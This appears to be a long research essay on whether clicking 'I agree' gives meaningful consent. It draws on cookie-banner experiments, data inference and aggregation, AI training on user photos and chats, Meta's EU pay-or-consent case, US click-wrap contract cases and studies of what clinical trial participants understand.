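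To learn what people want from a consent notice, van Schaik and Renaud (2025), in *A Value-Driven Approach to the Online Consent Conundrum*, interviewed 13 unemployed people in the United Kingdom and then surveyed 102 unemployed and 102 employed people. Both groups most valued a consent form that takes little effort. But the interviewees also wanted to know where a company stores their data and what rights they have, and some wanted to choose which data to share. Van Schaik and Renaud suggest that the form include what people value and that the rest be available on request. They measured preferences, so we do not yet know whether people would understand such a form better.

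### Whether the law should still require disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), Ben-Shahar and another law professor, Carl Schneider, had already argued that laws requiring disclosure generally fail, in medicine and lending as well as online. Their reasoning resembles Solove's chain but starts earlier, with lawmakers who must choose the right facts and companies that must explain them well. They do not expect simpler forms to solve the problem, because a complicated subject stays complicated even when explained in plain words.

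Customers are not the only people who read terms. Benoliel and Becher point out that consumer groups and review sites could compare contracts on everyone's behalf if the contracts were easier to read. King and colleagues criticise privacy policies harshly, but they needed those policies to compare six companies. Regulators read the policies too. Tao and colleagues compared versions of OpenAI's policy and found that, after Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT over alleged privacy violations, the company explained its use of data for training more fully and gave users more control over that use.

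This is a good reason to keep requiring companies to publish what they do, but it is a weak defence of notice-and-consent. Italian users of ChatGPT benefited because a regulator objected to OpenAI's practices, and they would have benefited just as much if none of them had clicked "I agree".

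## Consequences that cannot be known when the person agrees

Suppose the woman with the photo account reads the terms to the end and, with a lawyer's help, understands what the company may collect, keep and share. She may still not know what she has agreed to, because some of what will happen to her pictures depends on other people's data or on software that nobody has written yet.

*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that AI systems undermine three things people normally assume about consent: that it is for a particular purpose, that the person reasonably understands the possible outcomes, and that they can withdraw it. Letting a plumber into the kitchen on Friday meets all three conditions, but handing over twenty years of family pictures to an AI system may meet none of them, however clear the terms are.

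### What a photo archive can give away

A phone usually stamps each picture with a time and a place. Suppose a woman's photo archive holds forty pictures of coffee cups, all taken on alternate Tuesdays in a building that houses a cancer clinic. She would happily have shown any one of them to a stranger, but anyone who sorts them all by date can guess that she is ill or is looking after someone who is.

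Solove calls this the aggregation effect, a term that the Centre for Internet and Society's *A Critique of Consent in Information Privacy* traces to his book *The Digital Person*. Even a careful person cannot guard against it, because she decides about items one at a time, while the sensitive fact lies in the pattern they form. The items also often come from several organisations. A pharmacy may have records of her purchases and a phone company records of her movements, so the photo company could not describe the combined record in its terms even if it wanted to.

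Removing her name would help less than she might think. Suppose that nameless pictures from a city of a million people show that their owner lives in a certain district, as one resident in 100 does, has twins, as one in 50 does, and keeps greyhounds, as one in 100 does. Each fact fits at least 10,000 people. If the facts are unrelated, the number of people who fit all three is

1,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 2

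Inference goes further, because the company uses what it has learned from other people to guess something her own data do not contain. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* describes studies that combine a phone's location, call logs and screen time with machine learning to predict mental health conditions. The photo company might notice that customers who become depressed tend to take fewer pictures, take them later at night and include fewer people. If her pictures change in the same way, the company can label her as probably depressed before she has told anyone.

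The label may well be wrong. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 customers are depressed, and that the pattern appears in 30 of them and in 95 of the other 950. The company then labels 125 people, of whom only 30, or 24%, are depressed. An advertiser might still pay for that list, because a customer on it is almost five times as likely to be depressed as the average customer. Strangers then treat the other 95 as having an illness they don't have, a consequence of opening a photo account that no reader could have found in the terms.

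The company may also use the pictures in ways that did not exist when she uploaded them. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses how family pictures on Instagram can end up in the data companies use to train AI models. Someone who uploaded her children's pictures in 2012 could not have foreseen today's image generators, and neither could the company. The same happens with medical records. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* gives the example of a patient who agrees to diabetes research and whose data then help train algorithms for unrelated conditions or commercial products.

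To prevent such surprises, European law requires companies to state a specific purpose when they collect data. The Centre for Internet and Society complains that companies instead write phrases such as "to improve the user experience", which could cover almost anything. It attributes this partly to laziness and partly to the fact that companies often learn what data are worth only after collecting them. A European advisory body of regulators suggested checking whether each new use was compatible with the original one, considering how sensitive the data were and what safeguards the company had. Regulators can apply this test when a company proposes an image generator, but it would not have helped the woman in 2012 foresee one.

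Andreotta, Kirkham and Rizzi, who wrote about consent to the analysis of large data sets, call this the repurposed data problem. They identified two other problems, which *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics* phrases as the questions "How does it work?" and "Do I have a choice?" A full technical explanation of how it works could overwhelm people, so *Health Technology Assessment for In Silico Medicine*, which also summarises their argument, suggests explaining the context and the harm that a decision could cause. That is sensible advice when someone knows what the harm could be, but nobody can list all the possible harms from an archive that a company may combine with any other data and use for any purpose.

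### When other people agree

In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) argue that refusing consent protects a person very little once enough other people have agreed. Their main example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which customers were pregnant. A small number had in effect told it by signing up to its baby shower registry. Analysts worked out what was distinctive about these women's purchases, then searched all the other customers' records for similar ones. Target could thus pick out a woman as probably pregnant although she had never told it. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who disclose something make the choice for everyone else.

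Some basic statistics shows why a single refusal counts for so little. Suppose that 60% of pregnant women buy a certain combination of products, and that the company estimates this share from n women who have told it they are pregnant. The typical error in its estimate is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

With 1,000 women, the error is about 1.5 percentage points. If one of them refuses, the error barely changes. If 900 refuse, it rises to about five points, and the company's rule is still good enough for sending out coupons. The error does not depend on how many customers the company then applies the rule to, so a company with millions of customers needs only a tiny share of them to agree. The calculation assumes that women who join a registry shop like other pregnant women, which they may not. Barocas and Nissenbaum accordingly say that refusal loses its value as the group that agrees comes closer to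 a representative sample.

Refusing to share data still gives some protection. Target could apply its rule only to people whose purchases it had on record, so it could not apply the rule to a customer who paid cash and had no loyalty card. But she then has to avoid leaving any trace at all, which is much harder than keeping one fact to herself. Others may also be able to infer things about her from what her friends say and do on social networks.

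Notice-and-consent relies on people to protect themselves by refusing, so it is of little use to those whose refusal makes no difference. This is true even if Target's inference violated no one's consent, as one could fairly argue. People guess things about each other all the time, and a colleague who notices that a woman has stopped drinking wine does not need her permission to wonder why. Barocas and Nissenbaum conclude that society has to judge the practices themselves and decide which choices companies may offer people.

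Some data also belong to several people from the start. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) argues that one person in a group chat cannot consent for another without some legally accepted authority to represent them. The same problem arises with the woman's photo archive, which includes her sister and a dozen of her neighbours' children at a birthday party. Her click may permit the company to scan her own face, but it is hard to see how it could permit scanning theirs.

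### Software that changes after the click

*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (Steinberg, 2024) considers AI that can change how it works over time, even if a company's purpose stays the same. When a customer agrees, she cannot know what the AI will later become, so Steinberg holds that informed consent to certain kinds of AI is impossible. He calls this the problem of radical ignorance.

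*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* describes how medical patients could face consequences that cannot be known when they consent. Some systems could go on learning after a hospital has installed them. If one of them guides a surgical robot, a patient who returns for a second operation may receive treatment that differs subtly, or even significantly, from her first. The system may have developed a bias in the meantime, or undergone "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning from new cases destroys earlier abilities. A surgeon can warn her about these risks in advance, but cannot tell her how the system will change.

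Steinberg finds the same radical ignorance in settings where people seem able to consent, so he does not conclude that all such consent is worthless. Millum and Bromwich's *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* gives two examples. Miguel receives an experimental vaccine in a trial testing whether it is safe and effective, which nobody yet knows. Ezra has sex for the first time, without knowing what it is like. Most people would say that both of them consent validly, so Steinberg has to explain how consent can be valid despite such ignorance.

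Steinberg argues that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if certain institutional conditions protect the person's autonomy. Barocas and Nissenbaum describe such conditions in medicine. Before researchers propose anything unusual or risky to a person, they must convince expert colleagues and a review board that the likely value justifies the risk. There are also limits to what they may ask. Data & Society notes that participants in nearly all studies can leave at any time. Similar arrangements exist for the first trials of a drug in humans and for biobanks that store tissue for future research.

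Miguel's case therefore fits Steinberg's account well. Ezra's is harder to fit, since no board has vetted his partner. But he can stop at any moment, and the criminal law protects him if his partner doesn't stop. Perhaps that law counts as an institution, but so many agreements are made under some law that the account would then need to explain which laws are enough.

Being able to stop protects Ezra well because stopping ends the activity he agreed to. Miguel can leave the trial but cannot take the vaccine out of his body, so he depends much more on the people who checked it beforehand. The woman with the photo account lacks both protections. No independent body examined the system before she clicked to agree. She can close her account, but according to *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI*, withdrawing data after a company has trained a model on it is generally pointless, because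 the company cannot feasibly remove its influence from the model, which may still reproduce the data.

These protections help make Miguel's consent valid, but they do not replace it. A board that has made sure a trial is reasonable can authorise researchers to ask him to take part, but not to inject him if he says no. His answer means something only if he could realistically refuse, which brings back Andreotta and colleagues' question about whether people have a choice.

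### Outcomes that a person cannot value in advance

Ezra is also ignorant in a way that the philosopher L. A. Paul examined in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about most. Her best-known example, becoming a parent, can be both.

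Paul thinks that such experiences cause trouble for the standard theory of rational choice, which tells a person to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

expected value = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + …

In everyday decisions, people are unsure how likely each outcome is. Paul is concerned with uncertainty about what an outcome would be worth to them. People normally judge this by imagining the outcome, but they cannot do so reliably for an experience unlike any they have had. Perfect statistics would not solve this problem. If the experience also changes their preferences, they have to decide whether to judge it by the preferences they have now or those they will have afterwards.

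This problem is central to the dispute about psychedelic therapy, in which patients take a drug such as psilocybin as part of their treatment. Several researchers believe that the drug can transform people in both of Paul's senses. In 2023 Jacobs concluded that informed consent to the therapy is therefore impossible. He argued that patients understand a treatment adequately only if they can make a decision that fits their values, and that these patients don't know what the outcome will be worth to them or what they will value later.

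*Autonomy Under Ignorance* (Fyfe and Lanphier, 2025) discusses Daniel Villiger's opposing argument that ignorance of this kind does not necessarily invalidate consent. A doctor can tell a patient that the therapy may change her in ways nobody can describe, and she can understand that. The doctor cannot have a duty to tell her what no one can know. If informed consent were impossible, doctors would presumably have to turn away patients who wanted the therapy, and a rule meant to protect patients' choices would take this one away.

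These experiences may also be less special than claimed, because people can partly imagine a new experience from others that resemble it. Mathony and Messerli reported in 2022 that people predict their feelings about transformative experiences roughly as badly as their feelings about ordinary ones. That weakens the case for singling out psychedelics, but it also suggests a problem with consent to other treatments. Even if most patients were glad afterwards that they had taken the drug, that would not settle the matter, since the drug may have changed them into people who are glad. Villiger's argument seems better if the purpose of understanding is to let patients decide for themselves with the facts that exist, but Jacobs has a stronger case if the purpose is to make sure that they choose well. Philosophers disagree about which purpose it serves.

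### Ignorance that research would cure

More research would help some of these people. Once Miguel's trial is over, doctors can tell the next patient how often the vaccine causes a fever. A hospital can stop its surgical system from learning between tests, test each new version, and report the results to patients before using it on them. Where such research is possible, ignorance is often a reason to do it first, or to ask people to agree only to a tested version. Ignorance is a poor excuse for a company that could have checked what its software does.

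Studying the photo archive today would not reveal what a company will do with it in fifteen years, because that depends on inventions and business decisions that nobody has made yet. What researchers call dynamic consent helps by letting people update their permissions on a website or an app as new uses come up. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* doubts that this fully resolves the problem, and every new request also adds to the notices that people already ignore. The company must still ask before it trains a model on the pictures, because refusing afterwards changes little.

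Researchers can find out how many patients felt better a year after psychedelic treatment and how many wished they had never had it, and a patient considering the treatment should hear those figures. But neither research nor waiting would tell her what the experience will be worth to her, and her doctor should say so plainly before she decides.

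## How a click becomes a binding agreement

When the woman with the photo account presses "I agree", privacy law mostly determines whether the company may use her data, and contract law determines whether its terms bind her. A designer has already decided where the button goes, how it is labeled and how easily she can refuse.

### What the layout does to the answer

Most of the evidence comes from cookie banners, which ask visitors to let a website store small files that can track them. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the banner on a German shopping site and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. They first moved a notice with equally prominent "Accept" and "Decline" buttons around the screen. At the bottom left, 37.1% of visitors responded to it, compared with 2.9% when it ran across the top as a thin bar. The researchers suspect the bottom-left notice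 got more responses because it covered the text people had come to read.

The researchers next tested boxes that the site had ticked in advance. Some visitors saw a list of purposes, such as analytics and marketing, with every box ticked, and others saw the same list with the optional boxes empty. Among visitors who made a choice, 83.55% of the first group accepted everything, compared with 0.16% of the second, or two people out of 1,239. Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners, gave the researchers records of three million decisions on other websites, where the rates were 98.84% when every box was ticked and 5.59% when the optional boxes were empty. Most people submitted the form as they found it, so these rates don't measure how many of them wanted tracking.

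Taking "Reject all" off the first screen of a consent pop-up also raised the chance of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020). Forty people in the United States installed a browser extension for the study, which put consent pop-ups on the sites they visited. Adding detailed lists of purposes or companies to the first screen lowered the chance of consent by 8 to 20 points, though only 17 of 1,280 answers picked out particular purposes or companies.

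The participants were mostly students, but a larger experiment found the same pattern. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied 563 American internet users, first on 20 assigned websites and then during a week of ordinary browsing. On the assigned sites, 24% of choices on a neutral banner were refusals, and hiding "reject all" behind a settings button cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points. In ordinary browsing, it cut them by 9.4 points, from 14%. Acceptance rose less, by eight points on the assigned sites and five in ordinary browsing, because some people closed the banner or chose individual categories instead.

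Just over half of the participants (52.2%) believed that closing the banner rejected cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. Hiding the "accept all" option cut acceptance by 43 to 46 percentage points, so making an option harder to find can steer people towards privacy as well as away from it.

Colour and wording matter less, with some exceptions. In the American experiment, moving or highlighting "accept all" raised acceptance by less than four points. Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, tested six banners on 3,947 people in France, at the request of the country's data protection regulator:

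| Banner | Refused or customised |
|---|---|
| Neutral, with equal buttons | 17% |
| Decline option hidden on a second screen | 4% |
| Accept button highlighted | 18% |
| Decline button highlighted | 34% |
| Traffic-light colours and shield icons | 38% |
| Buttons worded in terms of being tracked | 47% |

Highlighting "accept" may have had no effect because people already accept by reflex, and half of those who accepted said they did so out of habit. A highlighted "decline" is unfamiliar enough to make some people stop.

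Utz and colleagues had found that neither changing "uses cookies" to "collects your data" nor adding a link to the privacy policy made much difference. A review of the field, *SoK* (2023), reports that most wording changes have no significant effect, but that button labels presenting the choice as a loss or a gain do. The French wording probably worked because it stated a consequence on the button, where people were already looking.

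It is harder to say which banner captures what people want. Bielova and colleagues note that 31% of their participants said they were not comfortable sharing their data in any way, so the 17% who refused or customised on the neutral banner looks too low. Farronato and colleagues estimate that about 62% of their participants' choices were meant as acceptance, close to the acceptance rate on their neutral banner. But these participants had agreed to install software that recorded their browsing, so they may care less about privacy than most people. The French 31% may overstate reluctance, since people can express a general dislike of sharing data and still accept a particular trade. Both studies indicate that a banner without a visible way to refuse gives a misleading measure of what people want.

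### Paying or consenting

A company can also show both options clearly and charge for one of them. In November 2023 Meta began asking Facebook and Instagram users in the European Union to choose between paying a monthly subscription for an ad-free version and letting it combine their personal data to target ads.

The case for making users choose between a subscription and giving up their data is that somebody has to pay for the service, and nobody has a right to a free social network. But a person who cannot afford the subscription gives up her data because she is short of money, and European law requires consent to be freely given.

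The European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law governing the largest online platforms, but did not forbid it to charge users. *Commission finds Apple and Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2025) states that Meta had failed to give people the choice of a service that used less of their personal data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* explains that this alternative had to be otherwise equivalent to the personalised service. The decision covered only March to November 2024, because Meta then added a free version that it said used less data.

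In December 2025 the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) announced that Meta would offer users a new choice from January 2026 between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for more limited personalisation. This version ran into the problem the banner experiments would lead us to expect. BEUC (2026), the European federation of consumer groups, complains that the new option came late in the sequence of screens, in unclear and loaded language, and that the design made the later steps look unimportant.

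BEUC still objected, arguing that the 2026 screens steer people towards full personalisation and break three EU laws, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *Organização dos Consumidores da UE alerta que modelo da Meta viola normas*. BEUC is a campaigning group, and the Commission has not made such a finding.

Neither Meta nor the Commission has published how many people chose the new option, which would be the best test. Infobae's *Meta creció solo 18% en publicidad en Europa* (2026) reports that Meta's European advertising revenue grew 18% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 33% in the United States and Canada. The new advertisements are based on what a person views in the current session and on basic facts such as age, sex and location. Meta says they use 90% less data and has warned that they sell less.

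Slower growth therefore suggests that many Europeans chose the option, though other things may have slowed the business too. Meta appealed the fine in July 2025, and the case was still open a year later.

### Choosing once, in the browser

Even well-designed banners use up time. Farronato and colleagues found that people spent 7.34 seconds on each neutral banner and visited about 53 websites a week. Valuing an hour at $36, they put the cost at

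53 × 7.34 seconds × $36 / 3,600 seconds ≈ $4 a week

In Farronato and colleagues' model, the best banner shows every option and treats closing it as acceptance, because most participants wanted to accept. It would leave a user 60 cents a week better off than current American practice. Letting people choose once in their browser would be worth another $3.70, even if everyone knew what closing the banner does. In a May 2026 summary, Farronato and colleagues say that browser controls improve welfare 150% more than banning manipulative designs, a smaller advantage than the earlier figures imply. The model ignores what one person's data reveal about others, so it probably makes acceptance look better than it is.

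In November 2025 the European Commission proposed similar rules in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Websites would have to let people refuse consent with a single click and could not ask again for six months. They would also have to obey choices that a browser sends automatically, although media companies would be exempt from this duty. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before any of this can become law.

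Utz and colleagues note that websites did not respect Do Not Track, an earlier browser signal, so a new one would need legal force. A browser signal is also better suited to refusing than to consenting. Someone can sensibly refuse all tracking in advance, but accepting all of it means agreeing to requests from companies she has never heard of, for purposes they have not yet named.

### A request to train on chats

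Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, faced similar design choices in August 2025, when it asked people on its free and individual paid plans whether it could train its models on their conversations. The notice announced new terms above a large "Accept" button. A switch beneath the button, in smaller type, allowed training and was already on. People could postpone the decision for about a month, after which they had to choose in order to keep using Claude. Anthropic would keep the chats for up to five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they did not. They could change the setting later, but that would not remove their chats from models already trained.

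The request had the advantages of appearing in front of customers and letting them refuse on the same screen without losing the service. But the cookie experiments suggest that whether the switch was on or off by default mattered more than anything else on the screen. Someone who pressed "Accept" to get past an update to the terms also agreed to training unless she noticed the switch and turned it off. We can't infer from the experiments how many people agreed this way, since people may take more care over their conversations than over cookies. A switch that was off by default, or two equal buttons with no preset answer, would have given Anthropic better evidence that those who agreed had meant to.

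### What American courts look for on the screen

American contract law starts from the duty to read, which means that someone who signs a contract is generally bound by it even if she has not read it. The rule exists to protect the other party, who could never rely on a signature if the signer could escape by saying she had not read the contract.

Because few people sign anything online, courts ask whether a reasonable person would have noticed that there were terms and whether the customer did something that clearly showed agreement. This test does not require the customer to have read the terms.

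In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone database on disc at the home-user price and resold the listings online. The licence, which was inside the box and appeared on the screen when he ran the program, prohibited commercial use. Zeidenberg argued that he could not have agreed to terms he saw only after paying. Judge Easterbrook enforced them because the outside of the box mentioned a licence and Zeidenberg could have returned the software for a refund after seeing the terms.

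In Specht v. Netscape (2002), people who had clicked a "Download" button to get a free program sued Netscape, claiming that the program secretly reported their activity to the company. Netscape argued that its licence required them to go to private arbitration. The page mentioned the licence only below the button, where users would have had to scroll to see it. The court held that a reasonable person would not have known it was there, so the users had agreed only to the download.

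Courts still decide such cases by examining the screen. In Keebaugh v. Warner Bros. (2024), a mobile game's opening screen displayed a notice that by tapping "Play" players agreed to the terms of service. The federal appeals court for the western United States held that this notice was clear enough to bind the players to the arbitration clause in those terms.

A year later, in Chabolla v. ClassPass (2025), the same court refused to enforce terms against a woman who had signed up for exercise classes through several screens. According to one notice, she would agree by "signing up", but the button beside it was labelled "Continue". On the last screen the notice began "I agree", and the button was labelled "Redeem now". The majority found no clear sign of agreement, and one judge dissented.

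These rules give companies a good reason to make their screens clearer but do little to make customers better informed. If ClassPass had matched the words on its buttons to its notices, Katherine Chabolla might well have been bound by the same terms without knowing any more about them. People who notice a link also may not take it seriously. One student surveyed by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch said of the policy links on a sign-up page, "Because the print is so small, [I] assume it's not important."

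Solove notes that American courts have not consistently treated privacy notices as contracts, and that most of the few customers who sued over broken privacy promises failed. The woman may therefore be bound by an arbitration clause she never saw, yet be unable to sue the photo company for breaking a promise about her pictures.

### Blanket assent

In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn wrote that people who sign a standard form specifically agree only to the few terms they discussed and to the general type of transaction. He wrote that they also give "blanket assent" to the form's other terms, provided that those terms are "not unreasonable or indecent" and do not undermine the ones they discussed.

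This fits the photo account fairly well. The woman knows she is getting storage at a certain price and that there will be rules, and she trusts the rules are ordinary. If one of them let the company sell her pictures to a billboard agency, her blanket assent would not cover it. But somebody has to decide which terms are unreasonable, and she will normally find out only after something has gone wrong.

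In 2022 the American Law Institute approved a restatement of consumer contract law. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law often influence courts. Under the restatement, standard terms become part of the contract if the customer agrees to the transaction after reasonable notice of the terms and a reasonable chance to review them. To balance this lenient rule, courts are to police what the terms contain. They can refuse to enforce unconscionable terms, roughly those that are grossly one-sided and imposed on someone with little real choice, and they can deny a company the benefit of terms that depend on deception.

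Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler, two of the restatement's three drafters, had found little reason in their research to believe that more disclosure would get people to read. If stricter assent rules only add clicks, it makes sense to focus on the terms themselves.

Consumer advocates and many state attorneys general opposed the restatement's drafts, complaining that they gave companies an easy way to bind people in return for protection that courts seldom provide. A judge can strike out a clause only if a customer brings a case, and arbitration clauses keep many cases out of court. The Supreme Court added to the problem in AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), holding that federal arbitration law overrode a California rule against certain class-action bans. The critics are right on this point, because the restatement relies on judges being able to see the clauses they are supposed to police.

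### When a defective request yields no consent

Under the GDPR, an American-style click is often not valid permission to use personal data. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent, and Nouwens and colleagues describe what else the regulation and European regulators require. People must be able to consent to each purpose separately, the request must name every organisation that will process the data, and refusing must be as easy as accepting. If a request does not meet these requirements, the company does not have valid consent.

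A preset switch like the one in Anthropic's notice would therefore not produce valid consent under the GDPR. The training could still be lawful, because a company may claim another of the regulation's grounds, such as a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh.

European contract law is separate from the rules on consent to data use. A 1993 EU directive makes unfair standard terms non-binding on consumers, even if they agreed to them. A European customer can therefore have a valid contract for the photo service, not be bound by its unfair terms, and still not have consented to what the company does with her data.

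Many companies ignored the stricter rules at first. In September 2019 Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 British websites that used the leading consent tools, and only 11.8% met three minimal conditions: an explicit act of consent, a refusal as easy as acceptance and no optional boxes ticked in advance. Half of the sites had no "reject all" button. Where a site listed the companies that would receive data, the median list had 315 names. Regulators have since become more active, and Bielova and colleagues report that the French authority has fined several companies for making refusal harder than acceptance. The 2019 figures are therefore a poor guide to compliance today, but they show that strict rules accomplished little while hardly anyone enforced them.

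### People who feel bound anyway

Most customers do not know any of these rules, and their beliefs about a contract affect whether they challenge it. The legal scholars Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Roseanna Sommers studied those beliefs in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine-Print Fraud* (2020). They described cases in which a seller lied about a product, the written terms contradicted the lie, and the customer signed without reading. American law often lets such customers out of the contract, because fine print does not automatically protect a seller who lied.

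Laypeople mostly thought that the customer had consented and that a court would enforce the contract as written, but people with legal training did not. The fine print also made laypeople less inclined to sue, complain or warn others about the seller. When told by the researchers that the law prohibits such deception, laypeople changed their minds about what a court would do but still tended to think the contract ought to be enforced.

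The participants were judging invented cases, and people who had lost their own money might be less forgiving. Still, the finding weakens any defence of unread terms that depends on customers fighting back. A company may profit from a clause it can't enforce in court if customers assume they have to obey it. The risk of a bad reputation also does little to deter a company when the customers it harms blame themselves.

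### Whether unread terms degrade contract or lower prices

In *Boilerplate* (2013), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argues that standard-form terms do two kinds of harm. The justification for enforcing contracts is that people agreed to them voluntarily, and stretching the word "agreement" to cover terms people never knew about undermines that justification. Companies also use forms to remove rights that legislatures and courts have given everyone, such as the right to sue. When millions of people receive the same form, the company has in effect changed the law for its customers without a vote.

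Ben-Shahar answered her in a review, *Regulation Through Boilerplate* (2014), and other scholars who apply economics to law have made similar arguments. In their view, a standard term is a product feature, like the thickness of a phone's glass. Standard forms save the cost of negotiating, and harsh terms reduce what a seller expects to spend on disputes. Competition then leads sellers to pass some of the savings on to customers, most of whom will never be in a dispute. The ProCD licence, for example, banned commercial use, which let the company charge households less than businesses.

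Suppose a clause saves the seller s dollars per customer, competition passes a share k of the saving on in lower prices, and the clause costs the average customer d dollars in lost protection. Customers gain from it if

k × s > d

Suppose a ban on class actions saves a seller 50 cents per customer, and 40 cents of that reaches the customer through a lower price. She is better off if the right to join a class action was worth 25 cents to her, and worse off if it was worth two dollars. The seller saves 50 cents in both cases. Because hardly anyone reads the clause, the value of the lost right has almost no effect on sales, so the seller has almost no reason to leave out a clause that costs customers more than it saves. Lower prices therefore show that sellers passed on some of the savings, but not whether customers were better off overall.

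Defenders reply that most terms never affect anyone and that a rule against them would raise prices for everybody to protect a few. That is plausible for clauses about late payments or which state's law applies. It is much less convincing for clauses that stop customers from suing, because these make it harder to find out how much harm the other clauses do. Radin's complaint about lost rights would remain even if customers saved money, since a person may reasonably object to losing her right to sue in exchange for a discount she didn't know about.

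## Informed consent in medicine and what patients understand

Contract law may bind the woman with the photo account to terms she never opened, but a surgeon who wants her consent to an operation has to tell her what it involves, what could go wrong and what else she could do, usually in person and with time for questions. Before she joins a medical study, an ethics committee also checks what the researchers plan to do and what they will tell her. We can therefore learn from medicine how much people understand when the person asking for consent has a duty to explain.

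### From trusting the doctor to informing the patient

Hippocratic writers told physicians to "Conceal most things from the patient". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* contrasts this advice with what doctors now expect of themselves. In research, the change began in 1947, when American judges convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The judgment included ten principles, now known as the Nuremberg Code. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* (2025) summarises the first as requiring people to consent without coercion or deception, and with enough understanding of the study's nature, duration, purpose and risks.

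Courts set consent rules for ordinary treatment later, and those rules were less demanding. In Salgo v. Leland Stanford Jr. University Board of Trustees (1957), a man's legs were paralysed after doctors injected dye to examine his aorta. The California court held that doctors must disclose the facts a patient needs for an "informed consent", which brought the phrase into American law. But it left doctors considerable discretion over how to describe the risks.

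Canterbury v. Spence (1972) reduced doctors' discretion over what to tell patients. A surgeon had not told a 19-year-old that a back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis, and the patient became partly paralysed. The court held that doctors must disclose whatever a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, even if other doctors would not have disclosed it. Koch (2024), in *Reforming Informed Consent to Include Comprehension*, quotes the court's view that true consent is "the informed exercise of a choice". Yet the same court said that a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to explain has done enough, even if the patient does not understand. Koch objects that consent under American law still depends only on what doctors disclose, and she wants courts to consider what the patient understood as well. She concedes that understanding is hard to measure reliably.

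British law has moved a little in her direction. In Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board (2015), an obstetrician had not told a small woman with diabetes that her baby's shoulders had a 9–10% chance of getting stuck during birth. The shoulders did get stuck, and her son was born with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of risks that matter to a reasonable person or to that particular patient. The judges added that a doctor does not meet this duty by bombarding a patient with technical detail or by getting a signature.

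In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the philosophers Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp explained why a signature proves so little. They distinguished two meanings of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally allows a procedure, with substantial understanding and free from others' control. The second is consent that satisfies the rules of a hospital or legal system. A 15-year-old may fully understand an operation and authorise it, but be too young for the hospital to accept her signature. An adult may satisfy every rule by signing a form he hasn't read, without understanding enough to give autonomous authorisation.

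Notice-and-consent is common in medicine. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) describes the "front-door consent" that clinics require before a patient sees anyone. It bundles billing permissions with legal disclosures, and patients rarely read these and must either accept them or go elsewhere. A better test of informed consent is what people understand after a researcher has explained a study to them in person.

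### How much trial participants understand

Most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, in which researchers compare treatments or test new ones on volunteers. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies of people who had agreed to join a trial, or whose parents had agreed for them. They estimated what share understood each part of what they had agreed to:

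| What participants had to understand | Share who did | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

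A placebo is a dummy treatment, and randomisation means that chance decides who gets which treatment. About half the participants did not understand these concepts. A person who does not understand them does not know how the trial will choose her medicine or whether she will get any.

These participants understood far more of what they had agreed to than people who click through a website's terms, but the figures depend heavily on how and when researchers asked. Studies used questionnaires or interviews, and the questions came anywhere from within an hour of signing to years later. Participants did worse on the purpose of the study, voluntariness and their freedom to withdraw when they had to answer in their own words. They were also less likely to name a risk the later they were asked, so some of the apparent lack of understanding is forgetting.

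Questions with fixed answers also let people guess. If a share k of participants know the answer to a yes-or-no question and the others toss a coin, the share who answer correctly is

k + (1 − k) / 2

If 75.8% answered a yes-or-no question about withdrawal correctly, and those who didn't know the answer guessed at random, only about 52% would have known it. This is the worst case, because many of the studies did not use yes-or-no questions, but it shows how much a convenient questionnaire can overstate how well a consent procedure works.

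Critically ill participants were less likely than others to understand the nature of the study or name a risk, and people with less schooling were less likely to understand randomisation and placebos. Participants in low-income countries were less likely to know that they could refuse to take part or leave the study. Tam and colleagues suggest that some may fear their doctor's disapproval. If so, they may know the rule but not believe it applies to them.

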